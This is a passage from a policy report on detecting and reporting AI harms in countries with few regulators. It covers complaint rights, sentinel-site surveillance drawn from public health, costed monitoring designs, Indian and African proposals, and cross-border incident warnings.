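Researchers and victims can't read the individual reports, but they can use the laws to get a regulator to look into a problem. Article 85 of the EU Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant authority. The person complaining doesn't have to be the victim, and the wording doesn't require them to live in the EU, so a helpline in Pakistan could apparently complain about a banned image app on sale in Europe. After a complaint, the AI Office can request documents and carry out inspections for the systems it supervises, even before it opens a formal investigation.

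The right to complain covers only breaches of the Act, so it may not apply to a harm that no rule anticipates. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article sets no deadline for an answer.

Writing to the company also makes sense. Article 73's deadline starts when the developer or deployer becomes aware of an incident, so once that duty takes effect, a dated letter will make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must already give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents, and check the news, research papers and incident databases for any they missed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

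A school that finds a fake image of a pupil could therefore write to the app's developer and complain to the national authority on the same day. If the family agrees, the school could also submit an account without names or images to a public incident database, where schools in other countries can find it.

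## Designing early detection for countries with few regulators and little money

A poor country may have no AI law, no budget for a new agency and nobody who has audited an algorithm. But its clinics, legal-aid offices and phone companies already deal with people whom AI systems have harmed, even if nobody records the cases as AI harms. The cheapest way to start is to connect these organisations. Public health services have done this kind of work for decades, and some of their efforts were expensive failures.

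### What existing organisations can see

| Organisation | What it may see first | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection authority | Lending apps that misuse contact lists, and automated decisions nobody explained | Authority over harms that don't involve personal data |
| Consumer authority | Buyers misled by the same app or fake endorsement | Access to the software, and usually any power over public bodies |
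| Ombudsman | The same benefit wrongly refused in several districts | Power over private companies |
| Clinic | Patients who followed dangerous advice | Time to ask, and a place in the file to write it down |
| Legal-aid office | Refusal letters that give no reasons | Cases from people who never look for a lawyer |
| Union | Drivers whose app cut their pay or locked them out | Contact with non-members, and the company's data |
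| Fact-checker | Fake videos and cloned voices | Harms that leave nothing to forward |
| Phone company | A burst of complaints about similar scam calls | Independence, if it needs the government's goodwill |

Few of these organisations record whether software played a part, so the first step is to check their files. In about a week, two people can read 100 recent complaints at each of three offices and mark the ones that mention an app, a phone or a decision by a computer. Each office can then add a question about software to its usual form and send one person to a monthly call to describe the strangest cases. Suppose a legal-aid office, a union and a consumer authority have each met two people whom the same lending app locked out of their accounts. Each office would probably put its own two cases down to bad luck, but people on the call would hear about all six.

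### What public health offers

Health services that can't afford to count every case use *sentinel sites*, selected clinics, schools or similar places that systematically record cases for a wider area. This suits new AI harms because investigators need a few well-described cases more than a complete count. Suppose twelve sites together see 24,000 different people a year, a harm affects 1 in 2,000 of them, and staff recognise one case in four. The sites will record an average of three cases a year, with a 95% chance of recording at least one. If the harm affects only 1 in 20,000, that chance falls to 26%. Choosing sites where the likely victims go therefore matters a lot for detecting rare harms.

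*Event-based surveillance* collects rumours, local news and reports of unusual events instead of confirmed diagnoses. During the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, village monitors learned to report six triggers, such as a sick traveller or an unsafe burial, and could also report anything else unusual. A similar list for AI harms might be:

- several people lose the same benefit, loan or job in one week, and nobody can explain why
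- a patient has followed advice from a chatbot that staff think is dangerous
- someone says that a picture or recording of them is fake
- an official says that the computer won't allow a correction
- anything else odd happens that involves a phone, an app or a computer.

The World Health Organization's minimum requirements for a national drug-safety system are a national centre with at least one full-time employee and stable funding, a standard report form, a database, an advisory committee that can judge causes, and a plan for communicating risks. *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* suggests that such a centre can begin inside a country's main hospital and spread to others later. An AI centre could begin in the same way, with one desk in an ombudsman's office. Its staff would also need to know how to identify the software involved, because a rejected applicant often can't name it, whereas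 a patient can usually show a doctor the packet of pills.

### How these methods have performed

Sierra Leone's village network had 7,416 monitors and 137 supervisors in nine of the country's 14 districts. Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015*, put its start-up cost at $1.3 million and its running cost at about $129,000 a month, or $17 per monitor. Between February and September 2015, the monitors raised 12,126 alerts. Only 287 (2%) met the definition of a possible Ebola case, and 16 were confirmed, out of 53 confirmed cases in those districts. Including start-up costs, the network cost roughly $180 per alert and almost $140,000 per confirmed case it detected.

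That makes the network look worse than it was. Ebola was already becoming rare, and each negative test helped to show that the epidemic had ended in a district. In one district, six patients had no known link to another case. Monitors found four of them within three days of their first symptoms, while the rest of the health system took five and seven days to find the other two. Monitors elsewhere also found three measles outbreaks that nobody had asked them to look for, which is encouraging for efforts to detect AI harms that nobody has named yet.

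However, monitors filed 95% of their alerts under "other", usually with too little detail to show whether one of the six triggers applied. A category for unusual events is useful only if the person who chooses it has to describe what happened. According to *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone*, the network also reached full size three months late, in June 2015, after the epidemic's peak.

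*People-centred surveillance* (Ratnayake, Tammaro and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 community surveillance systems in places affected by crises. Small numbers of sentinel sites did well. In the Central African Republic, volunteers in 24 randomly chosen villages detected more than 90% of deaths. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, monthly visits to selected households detected 87% of deaths, compared with 71% for a survey. Sites that look for AI harms will probably find a smaller share, because a biased loan decision is easier to miss than the death of a relative or neighbour.

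Several larger systems had problems. One in Côte d'Ivoire produced 1,857 cholera signals, but nurses could not verify any suspected cases among them. Liberia's network would have taken 19% of the government's health spending. In Haitian camps, threats against the people who visited households forced a system to close. Residents were also frustrated that the weekly visits brought them no immediate benefit.

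Drug safety monitoring in Africa shows that setting up a national centre and a reporting form isn't enough to get harms reported. *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance* describes most national systems in sub-Saharan Africa as not fully functional, with weak laws and health workers who know little about how to report. African countries have contributed only 0.8% of the reports in WHO's global database, according to *An Exploratory Bibliometric Analysis of African Pharmacovigilance Research Output Using SCOPUS*. Fear is part of the reason. In *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa*, most participants were afraid to report a mistake, even though reporting was voluntary in nearly all the systems.

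Ghana has one of the more promising arrangements for detecting harm early. *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* explains that almost every health facility there has a named contact person for drug safety, and that both patients and staff can report on paper, online, through an app or by phone. Naming a contact person is easy for other countries to copy and costs little. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* reports that community surveillance in Ghana also found more than 300 health events that would otherwise have gone undetected.

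### How many people to interview

A small survey is affordable almost anywhere. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 people has a 95% chance of including at least one victim of a harm that affects 1% of the population. That is enough to learn that the harm exists and to ask the victims how it happened. Estimating its frequency to within half a percentage point takes about five times as many interviews:

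*n* = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 1,500

Even then, the conclusion would only be that the harm probably affects between 0.5% and 1.5% of people.

Both figures assume that interviewers choose people independently from the whole population. In practice, they save on transport by visiting a few villages and talking to many people in each. Neighbours tend to use the same apps and deal with the same offices, so each extra interview in a village adds less information. With 20 interviews per village and a modest similarity between neighbours (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the required number of interviews almost doubles, to about 3,000.

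At $10 an interview, a survey of 300 interviews costs $3,000 and one of 3,000 costs $30,000. A country with little money should nearly always start with the small survey. The large one makes sense when a decision, such as how much money to set aside for compensation, depends on how common a harm is.

### Three designs and what they cost

The right design depends mainly on who can safely hold the reports. The rough yearly costs below assume that a professional costs $15,000 a year in the country, including office space, and $40,000 abroad.

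| | Regulator but no AI law | Civil society but no regulator | Government may punish people who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $37,500 (2.5 people) | $22,500 (1.5 people) | $60,000 (1.5 people, abroad) |
| Sentinel sites, at $50 a month each | $7,200 (12 sites) | $4,800 (8 sites) | None |
| Testing systems | $8,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Survey of 300 people, with preparation | $5,000 | $5,000 | None |
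| Phones, travel, translation | $12,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Legal help and emergencies | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$74,700** | **$55,300** | **$95,000** |

Even the most expensive of these would cost less in a year than Sierra Leone's network cost in a month, because they aren't meant to cover every village.

#### A regulator but no AI law

An existing data-protection or consumer authority is the natural place to run early detection, because it usually already has the power to demand documents. It would need a coordinator, a case officer and a half-time technician who can test systems.

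1. In the first two months, the team lists the automated systems that ministries use and the most popular lending, health and job apps. It also reads old complaints.
2. In the third month, it recruits a contact person at each of twelve sites, such as clinics, legal-aid offices, schools and union branches. They practise on 20 invented cases.
3. From the fourth month, each contact person reports every week, even if there is nothing to report. Otherwise the coordinator can't tell a quiet site from one where the contact person has left.
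4. When three unconnected people describe the same problem, the technician tests the system and the authority writes to whoever operates it.
5. After a year, the team replaces sites that have stopped reporting, and moves some to districts from which it has heard nothing.

The main weakness is that the authority may have no power over a ministry, or over a harm that involves no personal data or purchase. A written agreement with the ombudsman can cover some of these cases, and should be in place before the first complaint about a government system.

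#### A strong civil society but no regulator

In these countries, a legal-aid organisation or a university could host a coalition of perhaps eight groups, including a women's helpline, a union, a fact-checker and two clinics. A full-time coordinator would run a monthly call, and a half-time analyst would compare cases and test AI systems. The groups should agree in writing who owns the records and who may publish them, because coalitions can easily end up in disputes over this once a story attracts attention.

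The coalition can't demand records, so it has to collect evidence from the people affected. Drivers can bring payslips, applicants can bring refusal letters, and volunteers can apply to the same lending app, changing one detail between applications. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation has done audits for a decade, find that evaluators mostly need to know what happened to people and seldom need access to the model. If the evidence is good, a lawsuit can force disclosure, as one did in Buenos Aires.

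A company may also sue the coalition, so this budget has more money for lawyers. The coalition could run out of money if it relies on a single grant. Two funders with overlapping three-year grants would be safer than one large donor, even if the reporting requirements are tedious.

#### A government that may punish people who report

In such a country, nobody should keep a list of people who have complained. Encryption gives only limited protection, because an officer who takes someone's unlocked phone can read the messages. Early detection should therefore begin outside the country and require nothing from people inside it.

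A coordinator and a half-time security specialist would work from abroad. To test the chatbots and apps that people in the country use, they would hire emigrants who speak its languages. They would also search government tenders, company brochures and local news for systems the state has bought. Much of this work can reveal a hazard without a report from a victim.

Doctors or clergy whom victims trust might later pass on descriptions of cases, but only if they volunteer to. They should leave out names, places and exact dates. The coordinator would not publish anything based on fewer than ten such accounts, unless tests run from abroad can reproduce the harm and serve as a separate source. If the authorities question anyone involved, collection should stop, and the emergency fund should pay for that person to hire a lawyer or get to safety.

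This design costs more than any of the others and detects fewer harms. It could reveal that a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in a local language, but probably not that the police secretly score citizens. Some harms will go unrecorded, which is better than someone going to prison over a report. Findings from a safer neighbouring country that uses the same product can help identify some of them.

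### The Indian and African proposals

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes a national system in which an ombudsman would supervise a federated database. Regions and sectors would keep their own records, and a national office could search them. People could report through a website or WhatsApp, in regional languages and without proof. Analysts would rank cases by severity, with or without evidence. A public register called Public Sector AI Watch would list the AI systems that government bodies use on the public.

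The register may be the best idea in the plan, since someone who has lost a benefit could look up whether software was involved. Accepting reports without proof is also sensible, because the proof is often in the company's logs.

The planned order for opening the system is less suited to finding new harms. Raju and Ravindran would begin with a closed group of developers, deployers and trusted organisations, then add mandatory and voluntary reports, and admit citizens last. They want to improve the process before it grows, and they worry about false reports. But citizens are more likely to report a harm that developers haven't thought of. The ombudsman could open the system to everyone in one district and one language from the start without overwhelming the staff.

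The framework also calls for an independent ombudsman, but it places the board that manages incidents under the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that promotes AI. An office that answers to parliament would be more credible when the government's own software is at fault. Public databases already rely too much on a few enthusiasts. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. A proposed leaderboard for contributors could make this worse by rewarding people for sending many reports.

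A white paper from the Indian government's chief scientific adviser proposed a national AI incident database, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes planned guidelines for telecommunications, power and energy. In October 2026, the government promised to publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month that would cover harm to users, among other subjects, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The scope of a reporting system matters more than its launch date, because one built around power grids would probably miss welfare software and lending apps.

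The ILINA Program, which studies how poorer countries can govern advanced AI, has called for better monitoring in Africa. In a supporting post on the AI Incident Database's blog, Iradukunda asks local researchers, journalists and civil society to document incidents, governments to invest in national monitoring, and funders to support the people best placed to notice harm. These are the right people to ask, but the call includes no budget or design.

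Iradukunda stresses that the rest of the world can learn from African incidents about dangers such as terrorists' use of chatbots. This argument could also backfire, because foreign governments may well pay to learn about those dangers and care little about lending apps. Drug safety has already had this problem. Donors restricted their money to particular diseases, so African countries got reporting on malaria, vaccines and HIV instead of countrywide systems, according to *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*. Funders should pay for a channel that accepts reports of any harm, and let local staff decide what to investigate.

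Small countries can also share an analyst and a database. The smaller country in the earlier example, with 500,000 users and a reporting rate of 0.2%, could expect one report in ten years. Ten such countries together could expect one a year, or ten a year if sentinel sites raised the reporting rate to 2%. The countries would need to record the same information. When Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC's repository, only six fields matched.

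### Should funders require independent evaluation?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and only ten to fifteen by a strict definition. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. A search like this can overlook reports in local languages, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that published audits are rare.

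Their remedy is aimed at development banks, aid agencies and foundations, which pay for many of these systems. They want five conditions in every grant or loan:

- The project's budget includes an independent evaluation.
- The evaluation examines what happens to people, not only how the model scores.
- The funder adds AI risk to the checks it already makes.
- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the results.
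- The money goes to open tools that don't depend on one vendor.

About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate this funding at $350 million to $600 million a year, and they know of no funder in this group that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Spending 2% of the money on evaluations would pay for 140 to 240 a year at $50,000 each.

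The argument rests on the claim that the shortage is one of money, not skill, because people acquire skills once somebody pays for the work. There is some support for this. With Germany's development agency, GIZ, Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region using small teams, and found problems worth fixing in every one. A Ugandan system for estimating coffee yields, for example, needed a better balance of men and women in its training data. Financial auditing grew in a similar way after American securities laws in the 1930s created a demand for it. (Eticas gives no prices for its assessments, and its commercial arm sells audits, so it would benefit if funders agreed.)

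But several of their own cases had a problem other than money. Funders paid for audits of the child-welfare model and a job-matching system, but the institutions that commissioned the audits released neither. Amnesty International had the money and skill to audit Telangana's software but couldn't get access to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also write that the hardest constraint they meet is institutional. A landslide warning on a dashboard, for instance, is useless if nobody can pass it on to the village. Lack of money is probably the main reason so few audits begin, but funding doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the findings or act on them.

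The publication clause would help most with this, and there is some evidence from medicine that such rules work. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, 57% reported a benefit before registration became compulsory and 8% afterwards. Rules without enforcement achieve much less. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, yet fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. A funder can enforce its conditions more easily by holding back the last payment until the report is public.

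Funders' conditions won't apply to a lending app with private investors, or to a chatbot that people download themselves. An audit also examines one system over a limited period, so it can't replace people in clinics and legal-aid offices who notice when something odd happens.

### Sending a warning abroad

Suppose a coordinator has three reports that a foreign company's health app recommends dangerous doses in Swahili, and the technician has reproduced the error. The warning should go out the same day, because others can act on it before anyone knows the cause.

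| Recipient | What to send | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact questions and answers, the version, the language and the dates | The number of similar conversations in its logs, and a date for a fix |
| Local clinics | What the app gets wrong, and the correct dose | Similar cases |
| Neighbouring countries | The name of the app and the test that reveals the error | The result of the same test |
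| The developer's home regulator | The evidence, and the date the developer received it | Whether the developer has reported the problem |
| A public incident database | A summary | Matching cases elsewhere |

Every version should make clear whether the problem is only reported, reproduced in tests or confirmed by a doctor, and when to expect an update. No recipient needs a patient's name, phone number or village.

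Getting an answer from the developer may be harder. A country that makes up a tiny share of a company's market, and hosts none of its computers or staff, has little to threaten it with. The government has more influence before it buys something, when a ministry can refuse to sign a contract unless the developer names a contact person, promises to answer safety questions within five working days and accepts that payment stops if it doesn't. For apps that people download themselves, the regulator can turn to businesses that need a local licence, such as the phone company or payment service that collects the app's payments.

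Countries can also write to a company together. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) describes a closed meeting in October 2026 where several governments pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to report cyberattacks involving AI faster. A speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* argued that middle-sized and poorer countries can shape AI safety by pooling their resources and market influence. Without such pressure, a developer may tell only its own government. Hoefer describes an American disclosure process designed to inform federal officials, not the country where the harm happened.

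Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing incident reports. He told a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that knowledge about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, but that users also see serious failures and near misses that nobody is required to report, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on common categories, then test a secure way to exchange information. Finland and Norway said that expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Poorer countries should ask to join while the categories are still open, because categories drawn up without them may leave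 out harms such as a wrongly refused food subsidy.

### Extraction and surveillance

Some people object that monitoring takes data from poor countries for the benefit of rich ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make this complaint about AI in general, arguing that data and value move to the global North and that the South gets back systems nobody can check. Incident reports could easily be exploited in the same way. A company could use complaints in Hausa to improve a product that it then sells to the people who complained, and a foreign university could publish their stories without anyone in the district seeing the result.

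The organisation that collects the reports should keep the originals and share only summaries and tests. A written agreement can forbid a developer to train models on the reports without consent and payment. Local staff should choose the questions and put their names on the findings. People who report also need something in return soon, such as help with an appeal, or they will lose patience, as the residents of the Haitian camps did. But an urgent warning about a danger to life shouldn't wait for these negotiations.

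Surveillance is harder to guard against, because a list of people who have complained about the government is useful to the police. A federated database could add to the danger, since it lets a national office search records that people entrusted to a local clinic. The host should delete contact details when a case closes, log every search, and have someone outside the government check the log. The law should also bar the police from using the records to find people who complained.

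Much of the information needed for early detection is about systems, such as which software an office uses, which version, and how the software performs in tests. A public register and regular testing can provide this without collecting anything about citizens, so a country should build them before it builds a large database of complaints. If the host can't keep the police out of its records, it should use the design for hostile governments, even if the country has a regulator and good laws on paper.
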